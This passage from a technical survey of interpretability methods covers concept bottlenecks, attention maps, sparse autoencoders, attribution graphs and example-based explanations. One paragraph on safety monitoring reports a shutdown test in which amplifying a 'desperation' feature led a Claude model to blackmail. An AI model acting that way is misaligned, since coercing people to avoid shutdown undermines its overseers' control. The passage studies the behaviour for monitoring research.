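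Verghese and colleagues then measured how often correcting concepts makes predictions worse on CUB. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts, trained models with unnamed features on each set, and replaced predicted concepts with true ones in 512 random orders. Replacing all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty but increased it without the penalty. But users rarely check 50 concepts, and even with the penalty, 91.2% of the correction sequences passed through at least one stage where the average error was higher than before any correction. This increase was usually small, and at its worst stage it averaged about a quarter of the increase that full correction caused in models trained without the penalty. A second penalty, on any single correction that makes predictions worse, reduced the share of such sequences to 51.4% and almost eliminated the average harm,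 while accuracy remained at 78%.

These experiments show that leakage doesn't always make corrections harmful, and that suitable training can remove most of the harm. But a good response to corrections shows only that the output depends to some extent on the named concepts, and other information may still decide most outputs. Whenever the decision layer uses leaked information, the concept names don't fully explain the output, even if the leakage is otherwise harmless.

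Adding concepts can reduce the need for leakage. When Kalampalikis and colleagues added three concepts about seasons to the clothing task, the true concepts were enough to identify every class. They tested two models that pass on only yes-or-no concept values, which leaves much less room for leakage. With the original eight concepts, these models reached 52% and 58% accuracy. With eleven, both reached almost 91%, about two points below an ordinary network. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that for most real tasks nobody can list all the relevant concepts in advance, or afford to label them.

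In that case, a model can at least keep the unnamed information separate. Kalampalikis and colleagues did this with the original eight concepts, letting each class use only its intended concepts and one unnamed feature of its own. Accuracy was 57.10% without the unnamed features and 92.43% with them. The unnamed features varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't identify. They hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify. An explanation could list the unnamed feature's contribution separately, so that users would see when the named concepts were not enough.

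## Attention maps and the internal features of language models

Computing a feature's contribution from its activation usually takes more than one multiplication in a language model, unlike in a concept bottleneck model. Researchers long relied instead on attention weights, which are easier to obtain because language models compute them anyway.

A language model's input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are *transformers*, which hold a vector for each token and update it at each layer. Some of the updates come from *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. To update the vector for token $i$, a head assigns an *attention weight* $\alpha_{i,j}$ to every token $j$ it can draw on. The weights are positive and add up to 1. An attention map shows them as shading over the text, and readers may naturally assume that the darkest word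 mattered most.

### What an attention head adds up

The weight is only one of two factors in a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the current vector of token $j$, and $f$ transforms it with learned matrices. A token with a large weight adds little if its transformed vector is short.

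Suppose a head draws on two tokens in a film review, the word "dreadful" and the full stop after it.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Weight times vector | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.9 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.27, 0.36) | 0.45 |
| "dreadful" | 0.1 | (8, 6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |

The head outputs (1.07, 0.96). An attention map would put 90% of its shading on the full stop, although "dreadful" adds more than twice as much to the output.

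To rank the tokens by contribution, we need to know which direction the later layers respond to, as well as the length of each token's vector. Suppose a decision layer comes next. If the margin of "negative" over "positive" is $y_1$, "dreadful" contributes 0.8 and the full stop 0.27. If the margin is instead $3y_1-4y_2$, "dreadful" contributes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 and the full stop −0.63.

### The dispute of 2019

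*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a dispute about attention maps with experiments on recurrent networks. These older models process a text word by word, in this case both forwards and backwards, and an attention layer then combines the resulting vectors.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word and how much the output changed when they removed it. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the first measure and 0.30 with the second, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, neither average exceeded 0.14. When they used a simpler network that transforms each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity on film reviews rose to about 0.65.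 They suspect that recurrent layers mix the words, so the vector at "waste" also carries information from the rest of the review. This is an upstream gap, because the shading falls on one word while the vector reflects many.

The researchers then changed the attention weights and kept everything else the same. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A very different set, which emphasised "was", gave the same score of 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every collection. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few highly indicative words seem to determine the output, and changing their weights did change it.

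Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, but when evidence is redundant, either word could have been enough. Their results are a bigger problem for the attention map itself. If mixing has made all the transformed vectors equal to some vector $v$, the head outputs $\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}\,v=v$ whatever the weights are, so the map shows differences in weight that don't affect the output.

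Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more direct removal test. They set an item's attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Because they intervened at the attention layer, mixing in earlier layers could not confound the result. Some of their networks weight whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight left the class unchanged for at least 84% of the texts in each of four collections. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic.

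To allow for redundancy, they also removed items one after another until the class changed, and compared four orders of removal:

- by attention weight
- at random
- by gradient, meaning how steeply the winning class's probability rises with the item's attention weight
- by the gradient times the attention weight, which roughly estimates the item's contribution

Removing the highest attention weights first often changed the predicted class sooner than removing weights in random order. But in every network whose earlier layers mix information between words, removing weights in gradient order changed the class sooner than attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Ranking weights by the product of attention and gradient often reduced the number of removals slightly further. In networks without this mixing, attention order did about as well as gradient order or better. Serrano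 and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply mainly to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained networks with equal attention weights for all words and found that some tasks hardly need attention. On the hockey and baseball posts, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.934 with equal weights and 0.942 with learned ones. Results on these posts therefore can't show whether attention explains outputs in networks that need it.

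They also object that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. So they trained a single network to imitate the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. It learned to do this, and its attention maps differed substantially from the original ones, though less than those Jain and Wallace had found.

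Finally, they trained a simpler network, which processes words separately, to do the same task with the attention weights from each of the earlier networks. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
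| original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the imitator's on three of the four tasks, so they aren't arbitrary. But this test has the same weakness as ROAR, because it trains a new model. It shows that the weights mark words useful for the task, not that the original network's output depended on those words. Serrano and Smith's removals are better evidence about that. Wiegreffe and Pinter say the imitating networks are a reason for anyone who wants one true explanation from attention to be cautious. They defend attention mainly as *an* explanation, possibly one of several.

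### From attention maps to vectors

BERT is a transformer with 144 attention heads. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of these heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this finding with a norm-based analysis of BERT on 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia.

The marker has short transformed vectors, especially where its weight is high. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for these markers, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Because the weights have to add up to 1, a head can output almost nothing only if most of the weight falls on tokens with short vectors, or if longer vectors happen to cancel. The most heavily shaded token in such a map may therefore contribute the least to the head's output.

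Other researchers tried to fix attention maps by making the weights sparser or by guiding them during training. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these attempts and cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about attention when other methods already score the inputs' importance directly. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) tested whether attention-based explanations helped people understand a model and concluded that attention cannot serve as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) examined the dispute mathematically, noting that both sides had relied mainly on experiments.

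Much of the later work on language models decomposes their internal vectors into features instead of relying on attention maps. These methods still use attention weights, but as one factor in a longer calculation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit, or neuron, in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, so its activation is hard to name. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for more meaningful features. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an internal vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list of thousands or more:

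$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad x\approx b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j a_j\,d_j .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction, a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero and leaves the rest positive. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then explain an output by listing the active features. This again uses the highest-activation rule, so a listed feature may likewise have had no effect on the output.

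The last step of a language model resembles a decision layer with one class for every token in the vocabulary. If $u_t$ holds its weights for token $t$, the *direct effect* of feature $j$ on the margin of $t$ over a rival token $k$ is

$$a_j\,(u_t-u_k)\cdot d_j .$$

This is the contribution to the margin from the earlier examples, with $u_t\cdot d_j$ as the feature's weight for token $t$. Just before this step, transformers rescale the vector by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the formula is exact only if we hold that scale fixed and include it. A common tool, the *logit lens*, ranks the tokens that a feature's direction favours. It doesn't use $a_j$, so it shows what the feature would promote even when it is inactive.

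The direct effect leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature. Suppose two features have activations $a_1=a_2=2$, and a later unit responds only if their sum exceeds 3:

$$m=0.5\,a_1+4\max(0,\;a_1+a_2-3)-2 .$$

The margin $m$ is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. Removing feature 1 also switches off the later unit, so the margin falls by 5 to −2 and the output changes. The direct effect of feature 1 is only 0.5 × 2 = 1, which would leave a margin of 2 and the output unchanged. A gradient estimate correctly predicts that the output changes but overstates the effect. At the current activations the margin rises by 4.5 for each unit of $a_1$, which gives an estimated effect of 4.5 × 2 = 9. This is too large because the later unit can't fall below zero.

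### Features that track inputs and features that change outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often a feature's activation pattern matches its effect. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and used the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. They then gave each feature two scores.

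The *input score* is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on its list of 20. For the *output score*, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and increased the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then checked whether the listed tokens had become more likely. If $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

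$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p .$$

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse pattern. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8, for example, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.822, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

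Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but they may still affect the output through later features that promote tokens outside their own list.

The scores matter for *steering*, or changing features to influence what a model writes. Without selection, steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. The measure somewhat favours the output score because both use the same list of tokens.

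AxBench, an independent benchmark for steering, provides a better test. It scores texts on whether they include the intended concept, are fluent and follow the instructions. When Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1, their result rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20, a gain of 86%, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, a gain of 21%. They describe a nearly threefold improvement because they compare the filtered results with the 0.191 and 0.140 that the benchmark's creators reported. Asking for the concept in the prompt still did better, at about 1.07 in both layers.

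These results show that the texts activating a feature are a poor guide to its effect on the output. But the output score measures the effect of a greatly exaggerated activation on an unrelated prompt, so the results don't show which features determined a particular output.

One remedy is to describe features by their effects as well as their inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual descriptions, based on the inputs that activate a feature most, with two kinds based on its effect on outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They tested whether each description predicted what activates the feature and what the feature does. Combining all three kinds worked best on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract, and combining them with input-based ones sometimes revealed a meaning that neither suggested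 alone.

### Attribution graphs

A better description still doesn't measure a feature's effect on one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed *attribution graphs* for this purpose at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A graph traces how features influence each other and the output for a single prompt. Its construction takes four steps:

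1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses sparse features to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector between the attention steps. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, and copy its attention weights and rescaling factors as fixed numbers.
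3. Build a replacement model from the features and these fixed numbers. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature $s$ to each later feature or output token $t$ that it affects. The arrow's value is $a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, the activation times the total weight along the fixed paths between them.

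An arrow is therefore a contribution of the familiar kind, but its target may be another feature instead of a class score. To rank features by their effect along all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and divide by the total arriving at the same target. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, the *influence* of each node on each other node is an entry of

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I ,$$

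where $N$ covers paths of one arrow, $N^2$ paths of two arrows, and so on.

For example, suppose an output token receives 6 from feature F and 2 from feature G, while F receives 3 from feature H and 1 from G. F then accounts for 0.75 of what reaches the output and G for 0.25. H accounts for 0.75 of what reaches F, so its influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. G acts both directly and through F, so its influence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.44. H ranks above G, although H has no direct effect on the output.

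Because the ranking uses absolute values, G's influence would be the same if it had contributed −2 to the output token instead of 2. A feature that counts against the output can therefore rank near the top, like the royal beak in the second penguin picture, and a user has to look at the signs of the arrows to notice. The ranking also averages over the likely output tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it doesn't isolate the output token's margin over one rival.

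Even so, influence is a much better guide than activation. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn from an 18-layer model and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted these changes best, followed by direct arrows to the output, then activation. In a similar test of how features affect each other, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

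The graphs can be informative. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. One group of paths runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports names in general. Another runs from features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Suppressing either starting group sharply reduced the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

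### What the graphs leave out

A full graph can have millions of arrows, so users see a pruned version. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from displayed features. In one example, a graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and raising the score to 0.87 took 236 nodes. As with long lists of concepts, many small influences can therefore stay hidden.

The error terms hide another part of the calculation. They ensure that the replacement model gives the right output, but nobody can say what they represent or trace them further back. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request to write malware. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had activated the features behind the refusal.

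Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the head gave the first token a large weight, even when the errors are small. The weights, which the 2019 dispute considered as a possible explanation of an output, therefore need explaining themselves. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph accurately attributes the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model selected 1945. Further experiments showed that features active on correct answers play a crucial role, probably by affecting the attention weights.

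The graph also leaves out features with zero activation, though an output can depend on those features being inactive. The same researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote "can't answer" responses, and other features that suppress them when the question is about someone well known. To explain why the model answered, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't include them by default. PIP-Net's display of prototypes has the same limitation.

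Finally, the replacement model may reach the same output in a different way from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer. They recommend treating a graph as a source of hypotheses that experiments on the original model must confirm.

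### Information that is readable but unused

Language models often contain information that plays no part in a given output. Researchers detect information in a model with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to predict a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from those vectors. Suppose a vector has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 for the past tense and −1 for the present, and the margin is $x_1$. A probe can read the tense perfectly from $x_2$, but changing $x_2$ never changes the output.

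In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a test for this difference called *amnesic probing*. It removes a property from the internal vectors and checks whether the model behaves differently. But this can remove too much. If $x_1$ rises and falls with the tense, a probe can predict the tense from $x_1$ as well. Erasing tense then changes $x_1$ too, which may alter the output even if the model did not use tense itself.

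An active feature can also carry readable information that the model does not use. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example from a Claude model that had to name the colour of grass in one word. Two features were active on the same token of the prompt. Both respond to the word "green" in similar texts and favour tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

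The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The one that affected the first answer connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other connects mainly to features for the six-digit codes that web designers use for colours. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the code for green. Inhibiting the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The information in that feature was available for both questions, but the model's answer depended on it only when the question was about the code.

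They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's output on a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
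|---|---|
| texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| these texts and the tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| these texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| all three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given only the texts that activate a feature, which are the usual basis for naming it. Connections helped, but the ranking was still far from reliable. Ten groups are a small sample, and Goel and colleagues chose them because the features looked alike, so the results are weak evidence about features that are easier to tell apart.

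"Inhibiting" a feature in these experiments meant multiplying its activation by a negative number, which is a stronger change than removing it. In a model that only adds contributions, multiplying a feature's activation by −1 lowers the margin by twice the feature's contribution, so the contribution has to exceed only half the margin to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often needed negative multipliers to change an output meaningfully, perhaps because their features capture only part of each mechanism. So some features whose inhibition changes the output would fail the but-for test, because removing them would not change it.

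Selecting features by correlation has the same problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined methods that choose the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a behaviour. Across several tasks and steering methods, the highest-scoring features were not the best set for changing that behaviour. One reason may be that an autoencoder can split a concept among several features, so a short list leaves out others that would work about as well.

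The distinction also affects safety monitoring. Goel and colleagues looked at several features related to desperation in a test where an AI assistant learns it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refuses to take part. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail, while amplifying the others did not. Only that feature connects to later features about acting on desperation, and the others connect to features about discussing it. A monitor that raised an alarm for any active "desperation" feature could therefore flag many harmless conversations.

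## Similar training examples and retrieved passages

Many systems justify an output by showing a similar case instead of listing features. In *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) imagine a farmer who asks why a model forecasts a grass yield of 23 tons for next week. The system's explanation is that the weather and fertiliser use resemble those of a week two years ago, when the yield was 22.5 tons.

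Explanations like this are easy to follow. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which similar cases gave users more confidence in a model's predictions than lists of contributing features did. But systems that work differently could give the farmer the same reply. One system might copy its forecast from the most similar week on record. In another, a neural network might make the forecast before a separate program searches the records for a similar week. A language model might retrieve the farm's records, write an answer and cite one of them. Deleting the old week's record would probably change a copied forecast, but it can't change one that a network made without consulting the records. We would have to test the language model to find out whether deleting the record it cited changes its answer.

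### Neighbours that decide the output

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the closest stored example does explain the output, provided the display also shows the closest example from a rival class. However, these classifiers are often less accurate. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared classifiers that detect propaganda in sentences from news articles. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used the internal vectors of BART, a language model, had an F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for BART with an ordinary decision layer.

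Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, describe an image classifier that also lets training examples decide, but compares them one feature at a time:

1. Find the training image most similar to the new one overall, and take its label as a provisional answer.
2. Choose the features that are most informative about that class.
3. For each of these features, find the training images with the closest activations. Each one votes for its own label.
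4. Output the label with the most votes.

The display shows the matching regions of the new image and the training images that voted. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two images with the same explanation get the same output, but they assume that every vote agrees with the provisional label. This assumption excludes close decisions, where an explanation matters most. The provisional label also affects the result, because it determines which features count. If step 1 had found a jay instead of a woodpecker, other features would have counted, and a user shown only the votes would not know this.

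### Neighbours found afterwards

*The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) describes a *twin system*, which pairs a neural network with a separate program that looks up similar cases in the same training data. The network makes the prediction, and the program explains it by showing a similar case. The retrieved case therefore does not decide the output. It can still be informative if it resembles the input in the features that did, and whether it does depends on how the program measures similarity.

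Suppose a network tells woodpeckers from jays by two features, a red head and tree bark, and the margin of woodpecker over jay is

$$m=4\,a_{\text{head}}+0.25\,a_{\text{bark}}-9 .$$

The table compares a new photograph with two training photographs.

| Photograph | Activations (head, bark) | Contributions (head, bark) | Margin and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| new | 3, 8 | 12, 2 | 5, woodpecker |
| training photograph X | 1, 8 | 4, 2 | −3, jay |
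| training photograph Y | 3, 4 | 12, 1 | 4, woodpecker |

By activations, X is nearer to the new photograph, at a distance of 2 against 4 for Y. The display would then justify "woodpecker" with a jay, because both birds sit in front of a lot of bark. By contributions, Y is nearer, at a distance of 1 against 8. If $v_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the margin, the second distance is

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2\,(a_j-a'_j)^2}\, ,$$

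so a difference in a feature counts only as much as the decision layer makes it count. The margins of two inputs can differ by at most $\sqrt n\,d$, where $n$ is the number of features. For Y that is about 1.4, less than the new photograph's margin of 5, so Y had to get the same output. With a thousand features the factor is about 32, and the guarantee is much weaker.

Keane and colleagues report that most methods of this type search by activations. In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) proposed searching by contributions instead. When more layers followed the features, they estimated the contributions with DeepLIFT, a method that traces them back from the output. They then measured how often the nearest training image had the label that the network gave the test image.

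| Images | Agreement, by activations | Agreement, by contributions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | 81.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 78.3% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10, features from a network trained on ImageNet | 70.5% | 98.4% |

These results are less impressive than they look, mainly because the search already uses the output it is supposed to match. Kenny and Keane computed each image's contributions for its *predicted* class. Two nearly identical photographs on either side of a class boundary have similar activations, but the calculation multiplies those activations by different weights, so the photographs' contributions can be far apart. Kenny and Keane had also removed the training images that the network misclassified, although they say that keeping them hardly changed the ranking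 of the methods.

Their experiments on tabular data allow a rough check. On four two-class tasks, the network had a single output unit, so the prediction could not affect which weights applied. Average agreement on these tasks rose from 94.7% with an unweighted search to 98.3% with contributions, closing about two thirds of the gap to perfect agreement. On three tasks with more classes, it rose from 86.3% to 100%. Contributions seem to help, but using the prediction probably accounts for some of the near-perfect scores.

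Kenny and Keane calculate contributions to a single class's score, which include evidence that also supports the runner-up. Distances based on contributions to the margin between the two classes, as in the example above, avoid this problem.

### Similarity and influence

In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest training images are zeros that look like sixes, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. Their similarity to the 6 doesn't establish that training on them caused the mistake. That would be a claim about *influence*, the effect of a training example on the learned model.

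Koh and Liang defined influence in 2017 by asking what would happen without the example. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model's learned weights, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the weights it would have learned without training example $i$, and $\ell$ the loss, a penalty for giving the answer in question a low probability. The influence of example $i$ on a test case $z$ is

$$\ell(z;\hat\theta_{-i})-\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

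This is a but-for test applied to training. Retraining without each example in turn would take too long, so researchers estimate the difference using *gradients*, which describe how each example would change the weights if training continued.

A training example can be very similar to the test case and still have almost no influence on the output. In a model that consists only of a decision layer, an example's gradient is proportional to the model's remaining error on it. With two classes, the error is 0.01 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.8 if it gives it a probability of 0.2. For inputs of the same size, the second gradient is 80 times as large. Removing the well-learned example would hardly change the model, even if it were identical to the test case. This is usually another case of redundancy, since the model can learn the same thing from many other examples.

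Hanawa and colleagues tested 14 measures of similarity and influence on six collections of images, texts and tables. They used three tests:

- The *randomisation test* ranks the training examples once with the trained model and once with a model whose weights are random. A measure fails if the two rankings are much alike, because it then largely ignores what the model learned.
- The *identical class test* checks whether the top-ranked example has the same class as the output.
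- The *identical subclass test* merges the original classes at random into two large ones, trains a model on those, and checks whether the top-ranked example comes from the same original class as the test case.

The table gives a selection of the results, with average success rates for the two class tests.

| Measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance between raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
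| cosine similarity in the last layer before the output | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| cosine similarity across all internal layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| influence, estimated from gradients | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| relative influence, which adjusts for large gradients | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| cosine similarity between gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the last measure. Its score of 0.996 is partly due to a gradient's dependence on the example's label. Their derivation for a model with only a decision layer shows that the measure is the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the inputs. With two classes and no negative activations, this product can't be negative for an example that shares the output's label, or positive for one that doesn't, so the measure passes the class test almost automatically. The subclass test is more informative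 because an example's label doesn't determine its subclass.

The influence estimates did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many different test cases, regardless of class. That makes them poor illustrations, but it doesn't show that they had little influence. A picture of a dog can affect how a model classifies cats, such as by moving the boundary between the two classes. Hanawa and colleagues present the class tests as minimum requirements for *plausibility*, since users would reject the explanation "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) nevertheless uses both class tests to evaluate data attribution, the task of crediting an output to training examples. Used this way, the tests can penalise a correct attribution.

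A direct test would be to remove the displayed examples, retrain the model and check whether the output changes. Retraining is appropriate here because the claim that these examples influenced the output is a claim about what the model would have produced if it had been trained without them. It was a weakness in ROAR, which used retraining to judge explanations of an existing model.

### ProtoTEx

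Das and colleagues built a classifier, ProtoTEx, to make training examples part of the explanation without losing accuracy. Its F1 score of 0.75 matches BART's. ProtoTEx computes the distance from a sentence's internal vector to each of 20 prototypes, and a decision layer turns the distances into class scores. The prototypes are learned vectors that, unlike ProtoPNet's, need not coincide with any training example. To explain an output, ProtoTEx takes the five prototypes closest to the sentence and shows the training sentence closest to each.

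Das and colleagues call these five prototypes the "most influential" and describe the explanations as faithful by design, because a linear layer connects the prototypes to the output. But the ranking doesn't use that layer's weights, so, as with ProtoPNet's short display, the prototypes shown may not be the ones that most affected the output. The problem may be worse here because the layer receives distances instead of similarities, so a prototype far from the sentence supplies a larger number than a close one.

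One of the 20 prototypes represents sentences without propaganda. Suppose a sentence is 9 away from this negative prototype and 1 away from the closest propaganda prototype, and the margin for "propaganda" is 0.5 times the first distance minus 0.1 times the second. The negative prototype contributes 4.5 and the propaganda prototype contributes −0.1. The network would choose "propaganda" because the sentence is unlike sentences without propaganda, but the display would show propaganda that the sentence resembles. ProtoTEx rescales the distances for each sentence, which changes these numbers but doesn't make the closest prototypes the most important. The negative prototype seems to matter in practice. A simpler version without it had an F1 score of only 0.62, though its training also differed in other ways.

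The sentences shown can also misrepresent the prototypes. Das and colleagues listed the five closest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes. The resulting 100 places held 88 different sentences with the rescaling but only 17 without it, so without it nearly the same sentences would have illustrated very different prototypes.

They also asked people to predict the classifier's output from the five sentences. People were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% when they saw random training sentences and 40% for guessing. In a separate task, people who had to recognise propaganda themselves were right 59% of the time without help, but 38% when the outputs explained to them were all wrong. Similar examples can evidently persuade people to accept a mistake, whether or not those examples contributed to it.

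### Alike parts

Even a well-chosen example leaves the user to work out which similarities matter. For tabular data, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, mark the features that were important for both the case being explained and its nearest prototype, a representative training example. They call these features *alike parts*. Their method explains random forests, which combine many decision trees, and treats two cases as similar if the trees often sort them into the same final branches.

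The method computes a SHAP score for every feature in the case and in the prototype, squares the scores and divides them by their total. If $\hat\phi_j(x)$ and $\hat\phi_j(p)$ are the results for feature $j$, it marks the feature when the product

$$w_j=\hat\phi_j(x)\,\hat\phi_j(p)$$

is above the average for all features. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, add other ways to combine the scores and choose a cut-off.

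"Alike" refers to importance, so the values can be quite different. In one example from diabetes data, the method marks glucose for a person with a level of 102 and a prototype with a level of 62. Squaring also removes the direction of a feature's effect. For a person in the diabetic class with a glucose level of 100, the method marks glucose because glucose was also important for a prototype with a level of 152. The level of 100 may well have counted against diabetes, since the person with 102 was in the non-diabetic class.

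A feature can matter to both a case and its prototype without deciding the case's output. Suppose two features contribute 10 and 3 to a case's margin, and the constant is −5, so the margin is 8. Removing the first feature would change the output, but removing the second would not. In the prototype, the same features contribute 0 and 9, which gives a margin of 4 and the same class. If the scores equal these contributions, their product is zero for the first feature and positive for the second. The method therefore marks only the second feature and misses the first, which decided the case but contributed nothing in the prototype.

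The marked features may not be enough to determine the prototype's class either. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that dropping the unmarked ones can send the prototype down different branches and change its class, so they keep all the features in the display and present the marks as a guide to users' attention. The 2025 paper reports better user comprehension, but its experiments measured how accurately the nearest prototype predicts the class, and the 2026 paper leaves user studies to future work. A display could instead mark the features whose removal changes the model's output for the case, and show which of them the prototype shares.

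### Citations in retrieval systems

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to a language model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with citations. Unlike the cases in a twin system, these passages reach the model before it answers, so they can affect the answer. But the model may also have learned the answer in training.

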